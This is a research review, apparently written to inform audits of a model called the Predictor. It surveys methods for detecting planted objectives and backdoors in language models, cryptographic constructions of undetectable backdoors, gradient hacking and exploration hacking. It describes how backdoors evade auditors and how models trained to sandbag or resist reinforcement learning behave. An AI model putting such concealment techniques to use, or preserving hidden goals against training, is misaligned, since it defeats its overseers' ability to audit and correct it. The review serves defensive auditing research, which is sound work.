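In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues used six questions from that work to try to switch off the backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion weights. They built a direction from the questions and pushed the models' activations along it, but this worked no better than pushing in random directions. A direction built from the trigger itself did better, but someone who downloads a suspicious model wouldn't know the trigger. The experiment is consistent with the earlier detection result, because a direction can reveal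 that a behaviour is coming without controlling it. Finding a signal with these questions therefore doesn't guarantee a way to remove the backdoor.

#### Differences from an earlier version of the model

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that planting an objective leaves traces. The paper examines 33 test models that were either trained by other researchers or built from published recipes. Finetuning means training an existing model further, and it is narrow when all the new data concerns one subject.

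Their method compares a model with its earlier version. The researchers run both on the first few words of 10,000 web pages unrelated to the planted subject, and average the difference between the two sets of activations. To interpret the average, they translate it into the words it most resembles, and they also add it to the model's activations while the model writes. For a model with false beliefs about baking, the words included "culinary", and with the average added, a request for a joke produced a heading about cake baking.

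An AI agent that saw these results identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 exchanges. For specific details, the figures were 30% and 1%, respectively.

The auditor doesn't need the trigger, because the difference shows up on unrelated text. The researchers think the model overfits because every training example concerns baking, so it can lower its loss by always leaning towards baking. When they mixed the baking data with an equal amount of ordinary web text, the agents no longer identified the subject reliably. They also found little or no trace of this kind after broad finetuning, such as the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot.

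An auditor of the Predictor would have trouble using the method, because it needs a clean earlier version of the model to compare against. LawZero might have saved earlier versions, but if a goal arose during the main training, nobody would know which of them were free of it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that comparing individual neurons can also expose hidden behaviours in finetuned models, but that method needs the earlier version too.

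#### Comparison with a panel of other models

In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, Wu and Che (2026) compare the suspect model with other companies' models. They learn a shared library of features, the atlas, from four models of similar size, then use it to reconstruct the suspect's activations as closely as possible. Whatever the atlas can't reconstruct goes into a separate list of features, and an unusual objective should appear there.

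To test this, Wu and Che planted three objectives in a Mistral model and a Qwen model: promoting a fictional dessert brand, defending Ptolemy's astronomy and advocating the Flying Spaghetti Monster. The feature for the planted objective ranked first in the separate list in all six paired runs. Two existing methods failed to find it on Mistral. Wu and Che also reduced the planted behaviour to zero for all three objectives in both models by intervening on the activations.

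These objectives were unlike anything in the panel, which is the easiest case for the method. A Predictor that skewed its estimates of harm might use features that every model uses to represent cautious or dishonest people, and the library would then reconstruct them easily. Unusual features also aren't necessarily hidden goals. The same method found a group of features in the original Qwen model related to law-and-order arguments, and Wu and Che stress that this finding describes how Qwen differs from those four models.

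#### How quickly a model learns a behaviour

Auditors can also try to teach a model the behaviour they suspect. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, start from the idea that a model which already has a behaviour in some contexts should need less training to show it everywhere. They train the model on examples that openly show the behaviour, but let only a random fraction of the trainable weights change, usually between 3% and 25%. They divide the result by what the same training achieves when all those weights can change. A ratio near 1 means the restriction made little difference.

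Researchers planted five behaviours, such as leaving out warnings about danger, in versions of Qwen3-8B. Each behaviour appeared only when the instructions indicated that nobody would review the answers. Ten standard ways of provoking a confession could not distinguish these models from clean ones. Limited training distinguished all five from their clean counterparts, without the trigger. When the researchers had no clean models and instead compared different behaviours within each model, the method worked for four of the five. It failed for laziness, which none of the models learned easily.

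Seven AuditBench models also stood out from the clean Qwen3-14B, even though the training examples were only related to the planted behaviours. But an auditor still has to guess roughly what to look for. To test the Predictor, an auditor could train it on examples in which it understates the harm done by one chatbot, and compare its progress on those with its progress on similar examples about other chatbots. If the Predictor were protecting a drug company instead, this comparison might not reveal it.

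The four methods need different things from the auditor.

| Method | Comparison needed | Knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sleeper-agent probe | None | A few general questions. It needs no trigger to build, but it raises an alarm only on prompts that would set off the behaviour |
| Activation differences | The same model before finetuning | None about the trigger or the behaviour |
| Feature atlas | A panel of similar models | Texts on which the objective affects the activations |
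| Limited-parameter finetuning | Clean models, or other behaviours in the same model | Examples close to the hidden behaviour, but no trigger |

### How the training recipe changes the miss rate

If a tool detects traces left by the planting process, its success rate depends on how the researchers made their test models. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Model Organism Lottery* by planting three harmless quirks in two small models: false beliefs about cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines whenever the subject was military. They used up to seven training recipes for each quirk, which gave 61 models.

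A model that shows its quirk more often is easier to catch, so the researchers adjusted the training until the models in each group showed their quirks at similar rates. Nearly all the models had rates within 6 percentage points of their group's reference model. The researchers also checked that the quirks rarely appeared where they shouldn't. Differences in detection would then come mainly from how a model had learned the quirk.

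The differences were large for all four internal tools the researchers tried. Two recipes often made the quirk harder to find. In one, the researchers repeated a stage of the model's original training with part of its data changed to fit the quirk, instead of adding a separate stage at the end. In the other, called distillation, they trained a clean model on the answers of a model that already had the quirk. But the recipes had no general ranking, because one that hid the Italian quirk from one tool could leave the submarine quirk visible to another.

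Earlier studies had similar results. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find a backdoor's trigger when the auditor already knows the behaviour it produces. Their methods recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* reports a benchmark on which some techniques could flag a poisoned model, but none reliably revealed the backdoor.

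All this suggests that experiments with planted objectives make audits look better than they are. But Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, found that planting can also make them look worse, because narrow training may damage a model so much that a tool has less to read. They re-examined 19 of the models from Szablewski and colleagues using the logit lens, which translates a network's intermediate activations into the words it seems about to produce. The tool did better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. In one pair, both models expressed the cake quirk 71% of the time, but the logit lens found fewer words related to the quirk in the model that repeated itself in ordinary conversation.

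Planting an objective can leave obvious traces, which makes the measured miss rate too low, or damage the model, which makes it too high. Researchers can't tell which error is larger without checking each test model.

### Whether realistic recipes solve the problem

Researchers can reply that they could choose better recipes. Wang and colleagues propose testing every model organism before using it to evaluate a tool. It should show the planted behaviour under the right conditions, be about as capable as the original model, and have reasoning and activations that look like the original's on unrelated text.

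They also propose a way to repair a model that fails. If W₀ is the original set of weights and W₁ the set after planting, they use

(1 − q)W₀ + qW₁,

where q is between 0 and 1. If planting changed a weight from 0.30 to 0.50, a q of 0.5 would set it to 0.40. A lower q brings the model closer to the original but weakens the planted behaviour, so researchers have to look for a value that preserves both well enough.

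Recommendations for training test models don't all agree yet. Minder and colleagues advise mixing in as much unrelated data as possible, as long as the model still learns the objective. Wang and colleagues advise against mixing in chat data indiscriminately, because some models trained this way became worse at conversation and reasoned less naturally. Both groups prefer test models without obvious artefacts, but removing one artefact can introduce another.

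Better recipes would be worth having just to make the comparison between tools fairer, but they wouldn't show what a goal looks like when nobody planted it. Wang and colleagues measure realism by similarity to the original model, which assumes that a network with a goal of its own would look much like one without. That may be true, but it is part of what the auditor is trying to find out.

As the earlier example of 3 misses in 20 shows, an interval measured on one group of models can be misleading for models trained differently. In AuditBench, the best tool found 86.6% and 82.6% of the behaviours in the two groups of models trained on documents. An auditor who tested it on 20 such models would expect about 3 misses, and would report a miss rate of 15% with an interval of 3% to 38%. The tool's overall success rate of 58.0% implies that it found only about 31% of the behaviours in models trained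 on demonstrations. On 20 of those models, the auditor would expect about 14 misses, because the miss rate is about 69%, far outside the interval from the first test.

The interval covers only the sampling error from drawing 20 models from a larger supply made in the same way. Both groups in AuditBench had the same 14 behaviours and started from the same Llama model, and changing the training data was enough to raise the miss rate from 15% to 69%. A goal that arose on its own in the Predictor would differ from those planted in the test models in its content, origin and the network that contained it.

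An objective that was not planted on purpose might be harder to find, because its effects could be spread more thinly across the weights, as Sheshadri and colleagues suggest. It could also be easier to find. Taylor and colleagues point out that their red team trained the models directly to sandbag, so the models did not need to reason about it in text that an auditor could read. A model that sandbagged for reasons of its own might write those reasons down, or it might adapt to the audit and resist it.

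LawZero could still learn something by planting goals in small Predictors, both during the main training and afterwards, using several recipes and reporting the miss rate for each. If auditors often missed the goals under one plausible recipe, a buyer would have good reason to give little weight to a clean result. If they found nearly all of them under every recipe, the audit would have been shown to find goals of those kinds, but the buyer would still have to judge how similar an unplanned goal was likely to be to the planted ones.

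Behaviours that nobody planted offer a more direct test, and Kane and colleagues tried two. Gemma3-27b-it expresses apparent distress in some long conversations, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes says it has run code when it hasn't. Training only 5% of Qwen's trainable weights had 64% of the effect of full training on its false statements about running code. The figure was zero for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, which an extensive search had failed to provoke in Qwen. These results avoid the artefacts of planting, but the researchers could use the two behaviours only because other people had already discovered them. That means a test set built this way would contain no behaviour that all the earlier methods had missed.

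## Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

A miss rate describes particular auditors with particular tools, so better tools might lower it. But cryptographers have constructed networks with backdoors that better tools would not help detect. If certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, no test that finishes in a realistic time, including those not yet invented, can do much better than guessing whether one of these networks has a backdoor.

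### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, gave the first precise definition of a backdoor that no efficient test can detect. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a network that approves or refuses loans. The company delivers an accurate network but keeps a secret key, which lets it get any application approved by changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the amount. It could then sell approvals to the bank's customers.

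The definition compares two training procedures that use the same data. The honest procedure returns only a network, while the dishonest one also returns a key that lets anyone who has it change the network's output by changing the input very slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the networks from the two procedures apart.

Cryptographers make this exact with a security parameter n, which can be the length of the key in bits. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Its distinguishing advantage is negligible if, for every fixed power k, it falls below 1/n^k once n is large enough. For example, 2^−n is negligible. When n is 128, it is about 3 in 10^39, while 1/n³ is about 5 in 10 million. A backdoor is undetectable if every efficient algorithm has only a negligible advantage. It is black-box undetectable if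 this holds for auditors who can only query the network, and white-box undetectable if it holds even for auditors who have all the weights.

A network with the backdoor must therefore be as accurate as an honest one, because otherwise measuring accuracy would expose the difference. Suppose also that the honest procedure always produces networks whose outputs stay the same under any small change to the input. The dishonest procedure can produce networks that look the same to every efficient test, although each input has a small change that reverses the output. No efficient test of the finished network can then certify that it resists small changes, because the dishonest networks would pass any such test that the honest ones pass.

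Undetectability is defined relative to an honest training procedure. If that procedure already produces strange networks, a dishonest trainer has more places to hide a backdoor.

### A trigger that an auditor would have to forge

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a dishonest trainer can put a black-box undetectable backdoor into any network. They use digital signatures, which normally let people prove that they sent a message. The signer can sign any message with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with a public key. Without the private key, nobody can efficiently produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing many valid signatures on other messages.

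The backdoored network treats one part of its input as a message and another part as a signature. If the signature is valid, the network gives the output specified in the message. Otherwise, it gives the answer it would have given without the backdoor. Suppose a contractor trained LawZero's Predictor this way and sold signatures to chatbot companies. A signed question about a company's chatbot would get a harm estimate of 2%, and every other question would get an honest estimate.

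The backdoored Predictor and the honest one give identical answers until an auditor sends a question with a valid signature, so the auditor's advantage in telling them apart can't exceed the probability of forging a signature. An auditor with an advantage of 0.1 would have to forge one at least a tenth of the time, which would break the signature scheme. Secure schemes exist as long as there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Almost all of cryptography relies on the assumption that such functions exist.

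Guessing a signature is as hard as guessing the 128-bit password described earlier. If a question had only one valid signature, a string of that length, 2^60 guesses would find it with probability 2^60/2^128 = 2^−68. The theorem is stronger than this calculation because it also covers auditors who choose their questions cleverly and learn from each answer.

It therefore covers every behavioural check. The backdoored model would give the same answers as the honest Predictor on consistency checks, comparisons with recorded outcomes, measures of goal-directedness and matched pairs of questions. Only the contractor's customers would see different answers.

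An auditor who can read the weights has a better chance of finding the backdoor. The network has to contain a signature check, and in this construction a separate circuit performs it alongside the original network. The circuit contains the public key and ends in a switch that can override the normal output. Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the circuit. Choi and Wu (2026) point out in *Backdoors in ML Models*, notes from a cryptography course at MIT, that an auditor with the weights could inspect it directly. Some signature schemes need only a four-layer circuit, which might look more like an ordinary part of a network, but nobody has proved that it would escape notice.

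An auditor who finds the circuit still doesn't know how to trigger it, just as with Christiano's example of a model whose behavior changes only when it is given the factors of RSA-2048. The weights contain only the public key, so even an auditor who has read every weight can't efficiently find a single input on which the network's output differs from that of the network without the backdoor.

Catching the contractor's customers and examining their triggered inputs wouldn't help either. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that their backdoor is non-replicable, meaning that examples of triggered inputs don't help anyone make new ones. Further training would also usually leave the backdoor in place, because the circuit doesn't affect any input that the training data is likely to contain.

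### Random weights with a hidden alignment

The white-box result is harder to achieve, and Goldwasser and colleagues prove it only for simple kinds of network. The main one uses random Fourier features and has a single hidden layer. For an input x, it computes

sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) ),

where gᵢ·x means multiplying the matching entries of two lists of numbers and adding the results. The entries of each gᵢ are random draws from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, and each bᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1. Training never changes them and sets only the weights wᵢ.

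The dishonest trainer picks a secret list s and draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ·s is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding s to an input then shifts the angle inside every cosine by about an odd number of half-circles, which reverses the cosine's sign.

| | First feature | Second feature | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| gᵢ·x + bᵢ | 0.10 | 0.30 | |
| Cosine for x | 0.81 | −0.31 | 1.31 |
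| gᵢ·s | 3.5 | −1.5 | |
| Cosine for x + s | −0.81 | 0.31 | −1.31 |

The total changes sign, so the network's decision does too. This works for whatever weights training produces, as long as the total isn't too close to zero. The dishonest trainer can use the right data and follow the training algorithm exactly, changing only the random numbers. A complete record of the training would therefore not expose the backdoor unless it also showed where those numbers came from.

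An auditor with the weights can see every gᵢ. In most directions, they are spread out exactly as Gaussian draws should be. Along the direction of s, they lie in thin, evenly spaced layers. Cryptographers call this distribution "Gaussian pancakes". An auditor who knew s could multiply it by each gᵢ and see that the results all end in about .5.

Without s, the auditor has to find the right direction, and a close guess doesn't help. With 100 dimensions, the layers in this construction are about 0.05 apart and the weights have a standard deviation of 1, so about 80 layers lie within two standard deviations of the centre. If the auditor's direction is wrong by 3 degrees, the error shifts each point by about the distance between layers, and the pattern blurs into a smooth bell curve. Almost every direction chosen at random is wrong by more than 60 degrees.

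This explains why guessing fails but doesn't exclude a cleverer method. To exclude one, the proof relies on a problem called continuous learning with errors. An algorithm receives many pairs, each with a list y of Gaussian numbers and a number z between 0 and 1. Either z is random in every pair, or it is always the fractional part of y·s plus a little noise, for some secret s. The proof assumes that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the two cases.

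The argument turns any successful auditor into a solver for this problem:

1. A researcher receives a set of lists, which are either ordinary Gaussian draws or pancakes, and doesn't know which.
2. The researcher uses them as the first layer of a network and trains the remaining weights normally. Ordinary draws give an honest network, and pancakes give a backdoored one.
3. The auditor examines the network. If the auditor can recognise a backdoor, the verdict also identifies the lists.
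4. A method that recognises pancakes can solve continuous learning with errors, because keeping only the pairs where z is close to ½ turns the second case into pancakes.
5. Bruna and colleagues proved in 2021 that an efficient solution to continuous learning with errors would give an efficient quantum algorithm for finding approximately shortest vectors in any lattice, which is a regular grid of points in many dimensions.

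Many cryptographers believe that no such algorithm exists, and much of the encryption meant to resist quantum computers relies on related assumptions. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) describes a later and simpler proof that starts from ordinary learning with errors, an older problem that cryptographers have studied more. The paper also stresses that these results concern what happens as the dimensions grow. The results don't prove that the problem is hard for a network of any particular size.

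Within those limits, the proof applies to all the internal checks discussed so far. A probe, an anomaly detector or a new method of interpreting weights would fail on this kind of network unless it solved the lattice problem. Goldwasser and colleagues note that spectral methods, which are established techniques that look for directions in which data varies unusually, must fail too.

The weights do contain a trace. Goldwasser and colleagues note that a moderate number of samples holds enough information to identify the pancakes, so an auditor with unlimited time could find the trace. The result therefore refutes only the claim that auditors can find every trace.

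#### How much power the key gives

Anyone who has seen the same input with and without the trigger can subtract one from the other to recover s, so this backdoor, unlike the signature backdoor, is easy to copy.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) make a more serious criticism in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. They point out that Goldwasser and colleagues never showed that the key gives its holder an ability that others lack. In the random-feature construction it doesn't, because an outsider who has only the weights can efficiently construct inputs that mislead the network more effectively than inputs made with the key do. Bogdanov and colleagues credit this observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn.

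The outsider's method must work about as well on honest networks, because otherwise someone could use it to test efficiently for the backdoor. Honest random-feature networks are therefore already about as easy to mislead as backdoored ones. The theorem still shows that an auditor can miss a deliberate alteration to the weights, but this particular alteration makes the network little easier to mislead.

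#### A second kind of network

Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer that replaces negative numbers with zero. The random weights vary slightly more along one secret direction, which involves only a few of the inputs. Adding a multiple of that direction to an input raises the activations enough to change the output. To detect the backdoor, an auditor would have to solve sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA), the problem of detecting slight extra variation along an unknown direction that involves only a few inputs. The guarantee is weaker than for random Fourier features. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) note in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that an auditor's advantage shrinks towards zero as the network grows, but isn't negligible in the cryptographic sense.

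### A backdoor that leaves almost nothing in the weights

In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues proved a stronger kind of undetectability. Their backdoor is statistically undetectable, so even an auditor with unlimited time and all the weights does hardly better than guessing. The theorem applies to deep networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a table of random Gaussian numbers, which training never changes. This compresses n input numbers into a much smaller number, m.
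- The remaining layers roughly preserve distances. Points that are close together when they enter these layers stay close together, and points that are far apart stay far apart.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, like the brightness values of pixels.

The paper defends each condition by pointing to existing practice. Engineers do use random compression, and some limit how far a network can stretch distances because this makes it more robust. But a network that meets all three conditions is unusual. Even an ordinary classifier that reduces its data to ten categories at the end would break the second condition, because a later layer compresses the data again.

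This backdoor produces collisions, which are pairs of different inputs with almost the same output, rather than reversing the network's decisions. A collision could hide a change that the network should have detected. Choi and Wu describe a version of the random-feature backdoor that also produces collisions. In that version, each gᵢ·s is close to a whole number, so adding s barely changes any cosine.

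In the construction by Bogdanov and colleagues, the key is a list z of +1s and −1s. Multiplying any row of the random table by z, entry by entry, gives products that sum to nearly 0. For example, if the table has the single row (1.2, −0.5, 0.4, −0.3) and z is (+1, +1, −1, +1), the products are 1.2, −0.5, −0.4 and −0.3, which sum to 0. Adding z to any input then leaves the first layer's output the same, so the later layers can't respond to the change.

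Every large random table already has many lists that nearly cancel in this way, but nobody can find a good one efficiently if the lattice assumptions hold. The dishonest trainer avoids the search by choosing z first and then drawing a random table that z nearly cancels.

This procedure favours tables with more such lists, since each list is another way to arrive at the table. Suppose half of all tables had 99 such lists and the other half had 101. An honest trainer would draw each kind 50% of the time, while the dishonest trainer would draw the first kind 49.5% of the time and the second 50.5%. Even an auditor who could count the lists perfectly would have an advantage of only 0.005. Most of the proof is spent showing that the count varies very little from table to table.

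The theorem limits every auditor's advantage to about √(m/n), apart from a constant and a logarithmic factor. Bogdanov and colleagues also show that one easy test comes close to this limit. The auditor squares all the numbers in the table and adds them up. The total is slightly lower in a backdoored table, because its numbers nearly cancel along z instead of varying freely.

In a network that compresses a million inputs into 100 numbers, the total averages 100 million for an honest table and about 100 less for a backdoored one. But the total varies by about 14,000 between honest tables, so the auditor's advantage is only about 0.003. A clean result lowers the probability of a backdoor from 50% to about 49.9%. An auditor would need around 80,000 independently made networks from the same trainer to see the difference clearly.

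The guarantee is much weaker for small networks. In a demonstration on pictures of clothing, the first layer compressed 784 pixels into 256 numbers, so √(m/n) was 0.57. Bogdanov and colleagues did not calculate the exact advantage for that network, and the theorem does not guarantee that it is small.

#### What the trainer knows

The second half of the theorem is that no efficient algorithm without the key can find a collision nearly as close as the ones the key provides, if the lattice assumptions hold. The gap grows exponentially with n/m. In one experiment on a single layer with 100 inputs and 10 outputs, adding the key changed the output by about 10^−10, while the smallest change that any of three search algorithms found was 0.03.

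That key is too strong for the backdoor to be statistically undetectable. An honest table of this size would almost never have a list that cancels so closely, so an auditor with unlimited time could find the key by trying every list. Bogdanov and colleagues think efficient tests would still fail but leave the proof to future work. The trainer therefore has to choose between a stronger key and the guarantee against auditors with unlimited time.

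Suppose an honest trainer and a dishonest one happen to produce the same table and train it in the same way. Their networks have identical weights and the same collisions, but only the dishonest trainer knows where one is. No examination of the networks could reveal this difference, because it lies only in what the trainers know. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest a harmless use for such knowledge: a developer could prove ownership of a network by revealing a collision that nobody else could have found.

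This result comes closest to refuting the claim that a trace must exist, but it doesn't carry over easily to goals. Two Predictors with identical weights in the same setting have the same goals. So if one training procedure nearly always produced a Predictor that protected a chatbot and another almost never did, the two procedures would have to produce noticeably different sets of weights. An auditor with unlimited time could in principle compute how each Predictor would respond in every situation. This argument fails for a statistically undetectable backdoor only because the backdoor's key is stored outside the network. A goal that the network pursues without outside help has no external key, so the argument applies, though the computational results show that finding the goal could still take impossibly long.

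### Language models and hidden programs

Language models are much larger and more complicated than the networks in these proofs. Researchers have found two ways to extend some of the guarantees to language models, each with a substantial drawback.

Draguns and colleagues (2024) constructed what they call unelicitable backdoors in transformers, the type of network that most language models use. According to Eggen and colleagues, no efficient algorithm can set off such a backdoor without the key, even with access to all the weights. This is the language-model counterpart of the signature result. Adversarial training therefore can't remove the behaviour by finding examples of it, and tools can't reconstruct the trigger.

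However, the cryptographic machinery is in the weights, where an auditor could find it. Draguns and colleagues compile it into components of the transformer, and Eggen and colleagues say the construction isn't fully white-box undetectable. An auditor might therefore notice that the model checks its input for something, but be unable to discover what the model would do if the check succeeded.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) shows how to also hide the backdoor's mechanism. The method uses program obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it gives the same outputs at a similar speed but is very hard to understand. It requires indistinguishability obfuscation, which ensures that if two programs of the same size give the same output for every input, no efficient algorithm can tell their obfuscated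 versions apart.

A clean network and a backdoored one don't always give the same outputs, so this guarantee isn't enough. Goldwasser and colleagues had considered obfuscation in 2022 and thought that applying it directly would fall short. The proof by Kalavasis and colleagues also assumes one-way functions. With these, a designer can write a condition that some secret input meets but that looks just like a condition no input could ever meet. The argument then has two steps:

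1. No efficient algorithm can tell a backdoor with a real condition from a dummy backdoor with an impossible one.
2. The dummy backdoor never acts, so a network that contains it always gives the same outputs as the clean network. After obfuscation, no efficient algorithm can tell those two apart either.

To apply this, the trainer converts the neural network into a circuit of simple logical operations, adds the backdoor, obfuscates the circuit and converts it back into a network. The method works however the network was trained, and the backdoor is white-box undetectable and non-replicable.

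The first drawback is that the honest procedure must include obfuscation too. Kalavasis and colleagues argue that companies might want it anyway to protect their designs and training data. But the theorem only covers telling one obfuscated network from another, so an obfuscated network might still be distinguishable from an ordinary one. An auditor who received an obfuscated Predictor would know that it had been altered after training, and could refuse to approve it for that reason alone.

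The second drawback is the computation required. Bogdanov and colleagues describe indistinguishability obfuscation as far from practical, and Kalavasis and colleagues call their own constructions purely theoretical.

Signatures are harder to hide in text. A trainer can hide one in the least important digits of a picture or a loan application, but a changed word in a prompt is visible. For language models, Kalavasis and colleagues therefore assume that there is a steganographic function, which hides a message inside ordinary-looking text. Someone with the key could then rewrite a prompt to carry a hidden signature without changing its meaning.

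### How the constructions compare

Two papers from May 2026 try to extend white-box undetectability to image classifiers used in practice. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) prove that, if sparse PCA is hard, no efficient test can distinguish a backdoored pre-trained classifier from a copy of the clean one with random noise added. The proof does not cover comparisons with the clean network itself. Eggen and colleagues strengthen a direction that a classifier already uses to separate two classes, and they conjecture that no practical test can detect the change.

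The last column of the table uses the four versions of the premise from the start of this report: (a) a trace exists, (b) an auditor can find it, (c) an auditor can find it while the goal is inactive, and (d) these claims hold for ordinary training. None of the constructions refutes (d), because in every case someone planted the backdoor deliberately. They refute the other versions only as claims about hidden behaviour in general, and only if the hardness assumption is true.

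| Construction | Auditor's access | Hardness assumption | Kind of network | Version refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Black-box | One-way functions exist | Any | (b) and (c), for behavioural checks |
| Random Fourier features (Goldwasser and colleagues) | White-box | Continuous learning with errors | One hidden layer of cosines with random weights | (b) and (c) |
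| Extra variation in random weights (Goldwasser and colleagues) | White-box | Sparse PCA | One hidden layer with random weights | (b) and (c), with a weaker guarantee |
| Collisions (Bogdanov and colleagues) | White-box, with unlimited time | None for undetectability; lattice problems for the value of the key | Deep networks that meet the three conditions | (a), for backdoors with an outside key but not for goals |
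| Unelicitable backdoors (Draguns and colleagues) | White-box, but the guarantee covers only setting off the behaviour | Security of the built-in cryptography | Transformer language models | (b) and (c), for behavioural checks |
| Obfuscation (Kalavasis and colleagues) | White-box | Indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions; also a steganographic function for text | Obfuscated networks | (b) and (c) |
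| Added noise (Choudhary and colleagues) | White-box | Sparse PCA | Pre-trained image classifiers | (b) and (c), relative to the noisy copy |
| Existing directions (Eggen and colleagues) | White-box | Undetectability is itself a conjecture | Trained image classifiers | None proved |

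## Deciding whether the cryptographic results apply to a given network

The cryptographic proofs show that some networks can contain a behaviour that no efficient test can detect. They do not establish whether a particular network, such as LawZero's Predictor, is likely to be one of them. An auditor can learn a good deal about how likely that is without running another test on the network.

### Was there someone to plant it?

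Every construction requires someone to control the weights or the random numbers that training uses. Choosing the random numbers is enough to hide a backdoor in random first-layer weights. The other constructions require someone to change or rebuild the weights, although Eggen and colleagues need to change only one layer.

An auditor should find out who could have replaced the Predictor's weights at any point before delivery, and who supplied the random numbers. The cryptographic results are a practical concern if several contractors and a hosting company could have done so, but matter much less if nobody outside a small, well-supervised team could have.

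Behaviour that nobody can efficiently find can also exist in honestly trained networks, as do the collisions that Bogdanov and colleagues describe. But unless someone knows which inputs trigger it, the behaviour would almost never appear, because users are very unlikely to type an input by accident if no efficient algorithm can find it. The exception is behaviour triggered by a condition that may be met later, for example if someone publishes the factors of RSA-2048.

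### Could a goal have hidden itself during training?

LawZero most needs to rule out goals that nobody planted. Such a goal would have to survive training and end up in a form that no efficient test could recognise.

Hubinger's 2019 post *Gradient hacking* describes how a network might preserve a goal of its own by deliberately acting in ways that steer its gradient descent updates. For example, it could make its performance collapse whenever training began to change the goal, so that updates would tend to leave the goal intact.

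A toy calculation shows why this is harder than it sounds. Let g be the distance that training has moved the goal, and suppose that each unit of movement would lower the loss by 1. The network defends the goal by adding a penalty of sg²/2, where s is the strength of the defence. The total change in the loss is

−g + sg²/2.

If s is 10, this is lowest at g = 0.1, so the goal hardly moves. But at that point, reducing s also lowers the loss, by about g²/2 = 0.005 for each unit of s. Gradient descent therefore weakens the defence, the goal moves further, and the defence then weakens faster. The defence eventually disappears, although doubling its initial strength makes it last about eight times as long.

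Gradient descent adjusts all the weights at once, each according to its own effect on the loss, so a goal cannot prevent changes to the part of the network that protects it. Each update also depends only on the slope of the loss at the current weights, so the prospect of a lower loss later cannot preserve the goal.

A goal could still persist through real training in some cases. Developers usually cap the size of each update, so a goal that depended on very large weights might change slowly. A goal might also survive for a long time where the loss is almost flat. Developers can look for both conditions, but it would be harder to notice a network whose effects on different examples cancelled out when training averaged over them.

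There is little direct evidence either way. EleutherAI's *Obstacles to Gradient Hacking* summarises an attempt by members of the group to build a gradient hacker by hand. They found neither a good example nor a proof that one is impossible.

*Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* argues from research on making a model's safety properties resist further training. One method, TAR, optimises the weights directly for this resistance, but a few hundred steps of ordinary finetuning can consistently undo its effect. A goal inside a network could influence only the network's activations and outputs, while developers also control the training method. If developers can't make a model resist finetuning, a goal inside the model would probably be even less able to. The argument covers only finetuning on fixed examples, and it assumes that the model is not much more intelligent than the developers.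 Better methods of resisting finetuning would weaken the argument.

Reinforcement learning gives a model more influence over its training, because its own outputs become training data. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to hold back during reinforcement learning. The models did resist it, but simple monitors detected them, and finetuning on good examples quickly undid the resistance. LawZero's plan never to reward the Predictor for the effects of its answers should leave less room for this.

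Even a goal that survived in one of these ways would not have cryptographic protection. Reproducing the random-feature backdoor would require choosing random numbers that the trainer draws before training starts, and using obfuscation would require rewriting the whole network as a different program. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) say that ordinary training is unlikely to produce their obfuscated construction. They find it much more plausible that a trained network would be obfuscated in the informal sense of being very hard to understand.

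They also point out that developers have information that the defender in the proofs lacks, including the training data and training records. In the proofs' construction, a defender who had the original key could easily recognise the trigger. Nobody has shown that training records would be as useful for finding an unplanned goal, but the proofs don't rule it out.

### Could the network have learned the backdoor from data?

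Someone who can only add examples to the training data can still plant a backdoor. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that such a backdoor can't have the protection of a secret key. The paper, from October 2026, considers an attacker who has a secret rule for deciding which inputs are triggers. The argument has four steps:

1. The attacker labels a set of inputs as triggers or non-triggers according to the rule, and trains the network to misbehave only on the triggers.
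2. If this works, the network also misbehaves on most new triggers and on few other inputs.
3. Anyone can then use the network to classify inputs, by checking whether it misbehaves.
4. The attacker's training procedure has therefore learned the rule from labelled examples. A defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn it too.

If the attacker's network misses 5% of triggers and misbehaves on 2% of other inputs, a classifier made this way will be wrong at most 5% of the time. If a rule is too hard for any efficient algorithm to learn from examples, the attacker can't install it by this route. A secret key doesn't change the result. If the key is in the prompt, the defender can read it. If it isn't, it can affect the weights only through the labels, so the four steps still apply.

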